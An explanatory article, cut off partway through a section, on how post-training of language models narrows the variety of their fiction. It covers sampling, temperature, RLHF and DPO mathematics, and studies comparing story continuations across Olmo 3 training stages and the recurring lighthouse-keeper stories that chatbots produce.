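# Can language models write fiction in a non-human voice? Preference training and the narrowing of model-written prose

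## How models learn to write stories and what a non-human voice would be

A large language model is a program that writes text in small pieces, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers build these models in two broad phases. The first produces a base model, which can only continue a text in the manner of the documents it learned from. The second, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers requests, largely by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer.

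AI assistants write fluent fiction, but many readers find it bland and much alike. In the note *Generative AI mode collapse*, the essayist Gwern attributes the sameness to post-training. Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's output on a few favoured answers where many would be acceptable. The complaint raises the questions of whether post-training narrows a model's prose and whether a model can write in a non-human voice. Answering them clearly requires explaining how the training works and what "voice" means, since people use "non-human voice" for at least three different things.

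### What a base model learns

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. For any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Suppose the text so far is "The wise frog lived in a" and, for simplicity, only three words can follow: "pond" with probability 0.6, "well" with 0.3 and "cathedral" with 0.1. The program picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and picks again. The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

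During training, the program goes through real documents and adjusts its parameters, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probability *P* it gives to each token that actually came next. It does this by reducing the average of −log *P*. Because of the logarithm, a model that gave "cathedral" a probability of zero would incur an infinite penalty the first time a document put a frog in a cathedral. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, so if one frog in ten lives in a cathedral, the best possible model produces "cathedral" one time in ten.

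For this reason, Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, advises against the common description of these systems as predicting the next best word. The model produces a probability distribution over possible next words, and picking a word from it is a separate step with its own rules. Aboulalaâ adds that a high probability means "typical, not correct". A high-probability word is typical of the web pages and books in the training data, most of which are not literature.

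### Mean, mode and spread

A base model does not write a story by averaging the choices other writers have made. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang described that method in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (The New Yorker, 2024). He argued that a program asked for a long story must fill in all the choices its user has not made, and that one way to do so is to take an average of other writers' choices, which results in the least interesting choices possible. This is wrong for a base model because it uses "average" for three different properties of a distribution.

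The mean, or ordinary average, exists only for things that can be added up, such as sentence lengths, and not for words like "pond" and "cathedral". Even when every feature of a text has a mean, there may be no text that is average on all of them at once. When Gilbert Daniels compared the body measurements of 4,063 US airmen, he found no one who was close to average on all ten dimensions he looked at.

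The mode is the most probable single outcome. Here it is "pond", and for a whole story it is the sequence of words with the highest probability, which a random draw almost never produces. Aboulalaâ compares this to tossing a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is a hundred heads, but it turns up only about once in 38,000 attempts, and an ordinary run has around ten tails.

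The spread is how widely the probability is distributed over the possible outcomes. It is usually measured by entropy, the average of −log *P* over draws from the model, which is low when one answer dominates and high when many are about equally likely. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) used entropy to propose why the most likely text reads so badly. They hypothesized that text that seems human to people carries close to the average amount of surprise for the language, and that text with much less seems dull.

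Sampling from a base model therefore reproduces the variety of its training text, with dull frogs and odd ones in roughly their original proportions. A thousand samples should include some cathedrals. A reader can still dislike every story, since sampling doesn't favour good ones, but averaging would not be the reason. Chiang's remark fits better as a complaint about the mode and about systems that have moved towards it.

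### Temperature and top-p

Two settings alter the distribution just before the draw. Temperature stretches or flattens it. If *z<sub>v</sub>* is the raw score that the model gives to token *v*, the probability of drawing *v* at temperature *T* is

$$p_T(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over every token *u* in the vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to one. The effect is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. For the frog's home:

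| Temperature | pond | well | cathedral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

As *T* approaches zero the program always writes "pond". The order of the candidates never changes, whatever the temperature.

The other setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. The program ranks the tokens, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and rescales them. In the frog example, setting *p* to 0.9 removes "cathedral" and leaves "pond" with a probability of two thirds and "well" with one third. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, under the name nucleus sampling, to avoid two problems. Searching for the likeliest text produced bland, repetitive prose, while sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text, because thousands of bad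 candidates that are each very improbable are together likely enough to be a risk. Aboulalaâ calculates that if the bad candidates hold 3% of the probability at each step, a passage of 500 tokens is almost certain to include one, and the model then builds on the mistake.

Both settings reduce variety. A contributor to the forum discussion *LLMs and Literature* says that base models do not suffer from mode collapse except at low temperatures or when the list of candidates is cut off, because both settings make rare events even rarer.

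Raising the temperature is a poor way to reduce sameness when training has already narrowed the distribution. If "pond" has a probability of 98%, "well" 1.5% and "cathedral" 0.5%, doubling the temperature lowers "pond" only to 84%. Gwern calls temperature useless on such models in a note. That is too strong, since the probabilities do shift, but in a real vocabulary the same change also makes tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense in the sentence more likely.

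### One prompt through post-training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives "Write a story about a wise frog" as an example of what users ask for. The paper's system, InstructGPT, was the forerunner of ChatGPT and set the pattern for post-training. A base model given this instruction may continue with "Write a story about a brave snail" instead of writing a story, because on the web such a line often belongs to a list of exercises. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a base model responds to a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

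Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this. A contractor writes a frog story, and the developers train the model on the instruction and the story together, with the same next-token penalty as before. InstructGPT was trained on about 13,000 prompts at this stage. The examples follow a fixed format in which special markers separate the request from the assistant's answer, so the frog story is presented as an assistant's reply to a user.

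Today, another model often writes the examples a model learns from. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model that is unusually easy to study because its developers released the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 models first learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The conversational version then learned from another 2.2 million examples, whose sources include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A model trained this way can learn to write a frog story as an older assistant would before anyone has rated one of its own.

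Next come the ratings. In the InstructGPT procedure the model writes between four and nine frog stories, and a contractor ranks them. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, six pairs for four stories and 36 for nine. The developers then fit a reward model, a language model altered so that it returns one number for a prompt and an answer. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula for pairwise choices:

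$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> are two stories, *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of story *y*, *e* is the base of natural logarithms, and the left side is the probability that a rater prefers the first story to the second. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when the first story scores one point higher. Training sets the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

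A single score doesn't show how much raters disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time across all kinds of task. Under the formula, a story that half the raters love and half detest gets the same score as a story that everyone finds passable, if both win comparisons equally often.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the narrow sense, is the step that puts the reward model to use. The model writes frog stories, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring stories become more likely. The objective is

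$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, answers prompt *x* with story *y*. The 𝔼 denotes an average over prompts from a collection *D* and over stories that this model writes, so the first term is the expected reward. The reference model π<sub>ref</sub> is normally the model as it was after SFT. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) over the new model's stories. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

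Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the known solution to this problem, which shows what the objective does to variety:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best model, π*, multiplies each story's old probability by an exponential of its reward divided by β, then divides by *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose half of the reference model's frog stories close with a moral, and raters' slight preference for the moral is worth one point of reward. With β = 1, 73% of the new model's stories have a moral, which matches the raters' own split. With β = 0.5, the share is 88%. With β = 0.1, only about one story in 22,000 lacks a moral, although more than a quarter of the raters' choices favoured stories without one. A low β would likewise magnify any preference raters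 have for familiar prose.

A real training run may not reach this optimum, and Rafailov and colleagues credit the divergence term with preserving diversity. It does so only up to a point, because the average is taken over the new model's own stories, so a kind of story that the model has stopped writing drops out of the sum. If the model stops writing the half of its stories that have no moral, the penalty rises by β × log 2, or about 0.07 points of reward when β is 0.1, while the average reward rises by half a point. In the base model's training, the same omission would have made the loss infinite.

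Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same place with less machinery. Rafailov and colleagues solved the last formula for *r*, so that the model's own probabilities play the part of the reward, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. Training then needs only pairs of stories, a preferred one *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected one *y<sub>l</sub>*, and reduces

$$-\log \sigma\big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big)$$

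where *h*(*y*) is β times the logarithm of the ratio between story *y*'s probability under the model in training and its probability under the reference model, and σ(*a*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*a*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. The preferred frog story gains on the rejected one relative to where both stood in the reference model. The method has no separate reward model, and the model does not have to write new stories while it trains. Since the ideal solution is the same as for RLHF, so is the pressure towards whatever the raters favoured.

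*Tulu 3* (2024) named the newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and placed it after SFT and preference tuning. The reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right. This offers little help with the story about the wise frog, because a program can count the words or confirm that a frog appears but can't test for wisdom. RLVR can still affect fiction, because it changes the same parameters the model uses to write stories. Lambert says reinforcement learning is fairly surgical and tends to leave a model's general capabilities alone, but a test of capability would not detect a loss of variety.

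Current practice is more complicated than this sequence. According to Lambert, the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training, and some developers first train specialist models and then use all of them to teach a final model. When a finished assistant writes a dull story, the developers' choice of examples, the raters and the strength of β are all possible causes, and one cannot distinguish between them by looking only at the finished assistant.

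### Voice in fiction

Critics use "voice" for the impression that someone in particular is telling the story. Voice comes partly from diction, the choice of words, and rhythm, the length and movement of sentences. It also depends a good deal on what the narrator notices: on entering a kitchen, one narrator might see the unpaid bills and another the cat. The theorist Gérard Genette distinguished between who speaks in a narrative and who perceives, since the two can differ.

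Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, describes the critic Seymour Chatman's distinction between the real author, the narrator and, between them, the implied author, who is the personality a reader infers from the whole text. The implied author can differ from the other two. A kind novelist can write a book that implies a cruel author, for example, and a novel with a foolish narrator usually implies a clever one. Stylometry, the statistical study of style, relies on the same kind of inference, using counts of regularities in vocabulary and phrasing to identify writers.

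The scheme helps with machine-written prose because it leaves the real author out of the text. A base model has learned from millions of writers and can imply any number of authors, depending on how the text begins. An assistant answers from the single position that the chat format gives it. Whether post-training narrows fiction is partly a question of how many implied authors the model can still produce.

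### Three meanings of a non-human voice

A depicted non-human voice is that of a machine, animal or alien narrator who speaks in familiar literary conventions. A frog narrator might say, "I have been a frog for four hundred winters, and in all that time no prince has asked me how I was." The irony and timing are those of a human comic writer. Anna Sewell used such a voice in *Black Beauty* (1877), which a horse narrates. A reader needs only the text to judge whether the narrator is non-human and whether the performance convinces, and success would show skill at a human genre.

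A statistically non-human style is prose with measured features outside the range of human writing. A single sentence, such as "The frog, which was wiseness, ponded; the pond, which was frogness, wised; the wise, which was pondness, frogged," can only hint at such a style, because the claim concerns frequencies over many pages. Testing the claim would require comparing the prose with a large and varied body of human writing, including strange work such as Gertrude Stein's and James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which greatly extends the human range. A difference in averages is not enough, because model prose may use more similes than human prose on average and still fall well within what individual people write. The test does not measure merit, since random tokens sampled at a very high temperature would pass it easily. A model could also pass it while writing nearly the same story every time,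 so a non-human style is compatible with severe narrowing.

A voice from the model's own standpoint would convey a perspective that the model had not borrowed from human writers. A model might write, "I have never seen a pond, only the sentences people left around ponds, and the frog is where those sentences lean." But this could equally be a depicted voice, with a language model in place of the frog. People have written confessions by thinking machines for generations, and the training data contain them. Plain denials of feeling are no better as evidence. In one of Lambert's illustrations of the chat format, an assistant says "I'm just a computer program, so I don't have feelings", and a model trained on such examples will repeat the claim whether or not it is true.

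Evidence for this last kind of voice would have to come from outside the text. Researchers would need to show that what the prose conveys matches something in that particular model's workings, changes when they change those workings, and did not come ready-made from the prompt or the training data. Even then, a sceptic could accept that the prose describes the machine accurately and still deny that the machine has a point of view.

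## One model's fiction at four stages of training

Before developers released models from intermediate stages of training, people argued about why assistants' stories are so alike by comparing products that differed in several ways at once.

### The dispute over the cause, 2022–2024

The argument began with OpenAI's models of 2022. When users asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the base model davinci spread probability fairly evenly, though 42 was slightly more likely. Text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, chose 97 far more often than any other number. It also gave nearly the same evasive answer to many odd questions, such as whether bugs are real. When users had it continue a comic story about a lawyer hired to represent a chatbot, the lawyer kept walking out after a few lines. Users called this loss of variety mode collapse and blamed RLHF.

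They were wrong about how text-davinci-002 was trained. OpenAI's documentation of late November 2022 listed it as trained by supervised fine-tuning, on demonstrations written by people and on model answers that raters had scored seven out of seven. The next model, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF, but testers who gave it the same question found that it did not favor 97. On one of their prompts, the base model was the most predictable of the three. The testers saw no strong reason to expect RLHF to cause more collapse than ordinary fine-tuning, because ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks RLHF's divergence penalty.

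This reply was weak because it relied on random numbers. A random number is a single token, and sameness in fiction may not show in a single token. OpenAI researchers had once trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and every story it continued ended up at a wedding party. A story can reach a wedding in many ways, so each word along the way could have been about as uncertain as usual. Some users also found text-davinci-003 more monotonous than its predecessor when they asked for poems, although it did better on random numbers.

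Hamilton examined whole stories. The prompts asked three OpenAI models to write as authors of a given gender, ethnicity, education and sexual orientation, and also varied the audience, the type of story and the wording of the request. Each model wrote one story for each of the 1,458 combinations, for a total of 4,374. A program then grouped the stories by shared vocabulary. Most stories from the two older models fell into no clear group. Stories from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, formed distinct clusters, one of them around the words "kofi, tree, village, man". The names Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred regardless of the author described in the prompt. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found similar repetition in newer models in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*.

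Hamilton suspected that OpenAI had overdone the alignment training. The study can't confirm this, because all three models had some post-training and it included no base model for comparison. Text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, was one of the two more varied models, so the result is, if anything, evidence against the idea that RLHF alone is enough to make stories repetitive.

Kirk and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), using summaries rather than fiction. According to *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025), Kirk's team tuned seven-billion-parameter models to summarize text and found that RLHF made the summaries less varied than SFT did, by measures of both wording and meaning. The result may not carry over to fiction, because a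 good summary, unlike a story, has to stay close to its source.

### One model, four versions, three kinds of story

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared fiction from four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model: the base model and the same model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. Each later version continues the training of the one before, so differences in size, architecture or original training text can't explain a change from one to the next.

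The human stories came from three places. The New Yorker published 3,023 of them between 1945 and 2019, all under 5,000 words. Another 230 came from Tell Me a Story, a collection that 28 recruited writers produced in workshops from set prompts, with feedback and revision. The last 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish a story without review.

Li and colleagues cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. Each version of the model wrote five continuations from every cut, and the researchers compared these with the human author's own text from the same point. The base model received only the story so far. The tuned versions also received a target length and an explicit instruction to continue in the same tone, style and narrative voice, which is what the experiment tested.

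The results for The New Yorker were:

| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Spread of style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
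| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

### Topic jumps

To measure how a story moves between topics, Li and colleagues used a program that turns each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The jump between two neighbouring sentences is the distance between their lists. Unevenness is the standard deviation of a continuation's jumps divided by their average. Four jumps of 1.0 have an unevenness of zero. Jumps of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6 have the same average but an unevenness of about 0.35, because the story stays near one subject and then leaves it abruptly.

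The base model's continuations were 8% less uneven than the human ones. The gap grew to 15% after SFT and 22% after DPO, and stayed there after RLVR. The tuned model's jumps had become more alike, though on average they were slightly larger than the human ones.

Li and colleagues also shuffled the sentences. This lowered the unevenness of the human continuations by 0.023, to roughly the level of the fully tuned model's prose in its original order. It lowered the unevenness of the tuned model's prose by only 0.005. Evidently, the human writers placed their large and small jumps deliberately, and the model did much less of this.

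In one pair of continuations from Tell Me a Story or StoryStar, friends are drinking in a pub before an election. The human writer has them sing, sends them home in taxis and begins the next sentence on election day. The tuned model stays in the pub while the friends plan a street dance. Li and colleagues chose the pair to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often such cuts occur, but it suggests that in low-scoring text the model supplies the connecting steps that a human writer leaves out.

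### Emotion

A second program labelled each sentence with one of 28 emotions. Li and colleagues grouped anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust as conflict, and put confusion, curiosity, realization and surprise in a second group. They chose these two groups because theories of narrative treat them as sources of tension.

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict into its New Yorker continuations as the human authors did. SFT cut conflict's share from 47% to 11%, and the later stages brought it below 8%. Surprise and curiosity held up better under SFT, then roughly halved at DPO. The share of neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%.

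Post-training did not remove emotion in general. The final model's stories had slightly more fear and nervousness than the human stories (10.3% of sentences against 8.0%) and slightly more sadness and loss (10.9% against 8.6%). However, their characters seldom quarrel or feel surprise.

The classifier put only 66% of test sentences in the right family, judged against labels from GPT-5.5, which itself agreed only moderately well with human annotators. Li and colleagues simulated these errors and found that they would shrink a true gap of 20 percentage points to about 10, so the real differences may be larger than measured. The simulation assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes on human and machine prose. If professional writers express anger in ways that it handles differently, such as through an unreturned phone call, this estimate could be wrong.

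### Style

The style measures use another program, trained to represent how a sentence is written apart from what it is about. Li and colleagues averaged the sentences of each continuation into one point and asked how widely the points were scattered. They also measured how far the model's prose as a whole lay from the human prose, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(h,h')]+\mathbb{E}[k(m,m')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(h,m)]$$

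Here *h* and *h*′ are random human sentences, *m* and *m*′ are random model sentences, and *k* measures how similar two sentences are in style. The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last subtracts the similarity between groups. If the model wrote exactly as the humans did, all the averages would be equal and the result would be zero.

Spread and distance are separate properties, since a narrow cluster of styles can lie in the middle of the human range or away from it. The base model's styles were scattered six times as widely as those of the New Yorker authors, but they overlapped with the authors' styles and the distance between the two groups was small. By the end of post-training, the model's spread was about half that of the authors, and the distance had doubled, so its range lay to one side of theirs.

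One model's spread may not be fairly comparable with that of hundreds of authors, so Li and colleagues also looked only at the five continuations that each version wrote from the same opening. The spread among those five was 83% of the base model's after SFT, 37% after DPO and 43% after RLVR. They also repeated the comparison across stories with plain counts, such as the rates of commas and dialogue markers and the average length of words. On these counts the tuned model had 73% of the human variance, a milder narrowing than they measured with the trained style program.

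### How wild is the base model?

In the New Yorker figures, the base model is erratic and overwrought, while the tuned model is even and muted. The evidence is weaker for the base model. On Tell Me a Story, its share of conflict was 12%, against 11% in the human stories, and on StoryStar both were about 10%. Only its excess of surprise and curiosity appeared in all three collections. Li and colleagues suggest that the base model's heightened emotion comes from emotional genres being common in web text, but this doesn't explain why the excess of conflict appears only after openings from The New Yorker.

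The sixfold spread of style is also specific to this model and to New Yorker openings. In a control experiment on a matched set of stories, the base model's spread was three times the human level after New Yorker openings, but slightly below the human level after openings from the other two collections. Base models from three other families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3) had less than half the human spread after New Yorker openings.

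The sampling temperature may be part of the reason. All four versions wrote at a temperature of 1.2, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* gives 1.0 as the recommended setting for the Olmo 3 base model. Raising the temperature harms the text more when a model's probabilities are already spread out. The base model's New Yorker continuations averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the originals, which looks more like incoherence than stylistic experiment.

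### Which stage does the narrowing

On most measures, nearly all the change happened during SFT and DPO, and very little during RLVR. SFT removed most of the conflict, DPO removed most of the surprise, and the two stages reduced unevenness by about the same amount.

The step from the base model to SFT is harder to interpret than the later ones because the prompt changed along with the model. To test the prompt's effect, Li and colleagues gave the base model the continuation instruction as plain text. The instruction did not make its topic jumps more even, and it lowered the combined share of conflict and surprise on The New Yorker only from 79% to 69%, compared with 21% for the final model. It affected style much more, reducing the spread from three times the human level to 0.70 without any change to the model's parameters. Most of the apparent collapse of style at SFT therefore comes from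 the instruction. The tuned versions all share one prompt format, and in this control their spread was still lower, at 0.52 after SFT and 0.34 after DPO.

The clearest evidence therefore points to DPO. Human taste may not be the cause, because a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs in the conversational branch of the smaller Olmo 3. Li and colleagues list several possible causes, including raters who reward conventional prose and training examples written like practical answers, and say their experiment can't distinguish between them.

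*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* adds a qualification from that smaller model, which has seven billion parameters. The study drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much their meanings differed, averaged over 15 kinds of task. The conversational branch lost 38% of the base model's variety by the end of SFT and another 23 percentage points at DPO. The reasoning branch, which had learned from the worked answers of only two other models, lost 62% by the end of SFT and another 4 points at DPO. The two branches used the same training methods but different examples, so the examples seem to affect at which stage variety is lost.

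The conversational branch also started from the reasoning branch's already narrow SFT version. Training it on examples from a wider range of sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, so fine-tuning can widen a model's range as well as narrow it. The two branches still ended with almost the same variety. On story prompts, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about seven distinct stories by one measure, while each tuned model's answers amounted to fewer than three.

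A third branch skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its stories were as varied as the base model's but no better. An AI judge preferred them to the base model's in about half of comparisons, compared with more than 97% for the other two branches' stories. Nothing in this branch's training rewarded good fiction, so the result does not show that a model would keep its variety if reinforcement learning rewarded its stories.

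These results partly support both sides of the 2022–2023 dispute. Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model without reinforcement learning, as the case of text-davinci-002 suggested, and preference tuning can narrow it further.

### The same continuation for every kind of story

The human collections differed from one another most in style. On the discrepancy measure, the largest distance between any two of them was 0.61, compared with 0.01 between the fully tuned model's continuations of them. The gap between the most and least emotionally tense collections, counting conflict and surprise together, shrank from 17.8 percentage points to 3.3. Openings from The New Yorker and a self-publishing website led to nearly the same prose, although the prompt told the model to keep the style it was given.

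This bears on how many implied authors a model can still produce. The first half of a short story is a long sample of a writer's diction and rhythm, and a good mimic would continue different openings in different styles. The tuned model followed the style of the opening only weakly.

The distance between the model's style and human style doubled only for The New Yorker. For Tell Me a Story it fell at each stage, from 0.088 to 0.018, and for StoryStar it was small throughout. By these measures, the tuned model's single style stayed within the range of human writing, close to that of amateurs and workshop writers. This is evidence against a statistically non-human style in this model.

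Li and colleagues checked the direction of the changes in the three other model families, comparing only the base model with the finished one. Conflict and surprise together fell in all nine combinations of family and collection, and so did unevenness. Changes in style were less consistent. Gemma's stylistic spread dropped steeply in all three collections, to 9% of the human level on The New Yorker, but Llama's rose in all three. Post-training seems to commonly flatten rhythm and emotion, at least in these families, but whether it narrows style may depend on the developer.

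### Is it only good editing?

A defender of post-training could say that it does what a magazine editor does. Editors cut melodrama, smooth erratic passages and make the style consistent, and a base model's draft would need all of that. Li and colleagues give two replies to this objection.

They argue that the tuned model overshoots human levels of emotion and ends up farther from them than the base model was. Their New Yorker figures support only part of this. Conflict went from 27 percentage points above the human level to 12 below it, and surprise from about 12 above to 8 below, so the tuned model ended closer to the human stories on both. Only the share of neutral sentences ended farther away, and by less than one point. The tuned model did overshoot, though. Its stories had well under half as much conflict as the human ones, and an editor trying to match the magazine would have had no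 reason to cut that much.

Their other reply is stronger. The New Yorker stories had been professionally edited, yet they are the ones the tuned model's prose resembles least. Editing also doesn't explain why continuations of different stories become alike, since editors don't normally make different stories read the same.

Li and colleagues ran no test with readers, so the study doesn't establish that readers would mind the similarity between the model's stories. They also make no claim about quality. The stories were all short and in English, and one magazine can't represent all professional fiction. Each continuation also inherits its characters and situation from the human opening, so the study may underestimate how alike a model's stories are when the model invents everything itself.

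### Why other studies find more novelty after post-training

Two studies from 2025 found that post-training makes creative writing more diverse or more novel. Their measures differ from the ones used above, so the results don't really conflict.

Shypula and colleagues argue that variety is worth little if most of the output is bad. They compared base, SFT and preference-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families on 100 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini judging both the quality of each text and the similarity of each pair. For two texts *g* and *g*′ their measure of diversity is

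$$d(g,g')=V(g)\times V(g')\times\big(1-\mathrm{Sim}(g,g')\big)$$

where *V* is quality and Sim is similarity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a base model's frog stories have a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.2. Their score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.128. If tuning raises the quality to 0.8 and the similarity to 0.6, the score becomes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.256. The stories are half as different from one another and the measured diversity has doubled, because quality enters the formula twice.

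The actual results followed this pattern. Preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models when quality counted (an effect size of 1.5 standard deviations) and lower when it didn't (2.4). For computer programs, the study also looked at only the valid outputs and found more duplicates after preference tuning, so the gain came from more usable programs, not more variety among them. The study didn't run this test on stories.

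To measure novelty, *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculated the share of short word sequences in a text that appeared nowhere in the model's training data. It combined this share, *o*, with a quality score from GPT-4o, *q*, by taking their harmonic mean, 2*oq*/(*o* + *q*), which is high only if both are high. An earlier seven-billion-parameter OLMo model scored higher after SFT and DPO than before. Its quality score for completing simple children's stories rose from 0.77 to 0.85, and the share of unseen five-word sequences rose from 37% to 42%. For single lines of poetry, the unseen share rose from 41% to 71%.

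The experiment generated one output per prompt and compared it only with the training data, not with the model's other outputs. A model that kept telling the same story would still score very well if its wording didn't appear in the training data. The originality finding also depends on the comparison text. Padmakumar and colleagues note that another group found less originality after RLHF, and suggest that the results differed because that group compared outputs with a large collection of internet text instead of the model's own training data. Their own result comes from a single pair of models.

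A model's stories can be varied in wording but repetitive in content. On story prompts, the reasoning branch of the smaller Olmo 3 rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in variety of wording but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in variety of meaning. Shypula and colleagues also found more varied wording in preference-tuned stories. A count of distinct phrases would have shown an improvement in both cases.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) has the opposite emphasis. According to Li and colleagues' summary, base models did better than their aligned versions on tasks that require unpredictable output, including creative writing. Such tasks favour base models because their output is less predictable. Someone who wants a single frog story will probably get a better one from the tuned model, but won't be able to tell how closely it resembles the story the next person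 gets.

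## Twenty thousand stories and their recurring lighthouse keeper

Unlike Li and colleagues, who supplied the opening of every story, Hamilton and Mimno left every choice to the model in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They sent five prompts, including "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times each to each of four models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and the reasoning version of the smaller Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. The models wrote 20,000 stories, or 12.8 million words, for $180.

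### What the stories have in common

A lighthouse appears in 51.2% of the stories, the word "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. Two thirds of the stories contain at least one of the three. In one Gemini story, Elias has spent forty years in an obsidian tower, tending a captured nebula that signals to the stars. More than half of Claude's stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

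To find the words that recur most, Hamilton and Mimno had another model list the names, places and professions in each story. They kept the words that at least two of the four models used and searched for the smallest set that covered most of the stories. Eleven words remained: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor, and one place, the lighthouse. At least one of these words appears in 88.3% of the stories. Adding 50 more words raises the coverage to 98%.

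The 88.3% figure is partly a product of the method, since the researchers picked the eleven words because they covered these particular stories. Some set of eleven words would cover a fair share of any collection. A comparison with published novels is more informative. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories, and "lighthouse" about 550 times. "Baker" and "mayor" are only seven or eight times as frequent, because human authors write about bakers and mayors too.

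Hamilton and Mimno write that the models differ little. That is true of the lighthouse, which every model mentions at least 240 times as often as novelists do, but the characters' names vary by model. Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo 3's, and each name is at least ten times as frequent in that model's stories as in any other model's. Claude rarely uses any of them.

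A person could have written any one of these stories, and they seem odd only when counted in bulk. They are therefore evidence of sameness, but not much evidence about whether a model's prose is non-human. The keeper now also reaches human readers through YouTube, fake news sites and self-published books on Amazon. In 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, the software engineer Daniel May says that people were not searching Google for "Elias Thorne" until late 2025.

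### The search for a source

A model might repeat these words simply because its training text does. Hamilton and Mimno therefore looked for a body of text in which the words were already common. They first checked 2,700 published English-language novels from 2007 to 2021, then 272,600 amateur stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts. Only 235 of the Reddit stories mention a lighthouse.

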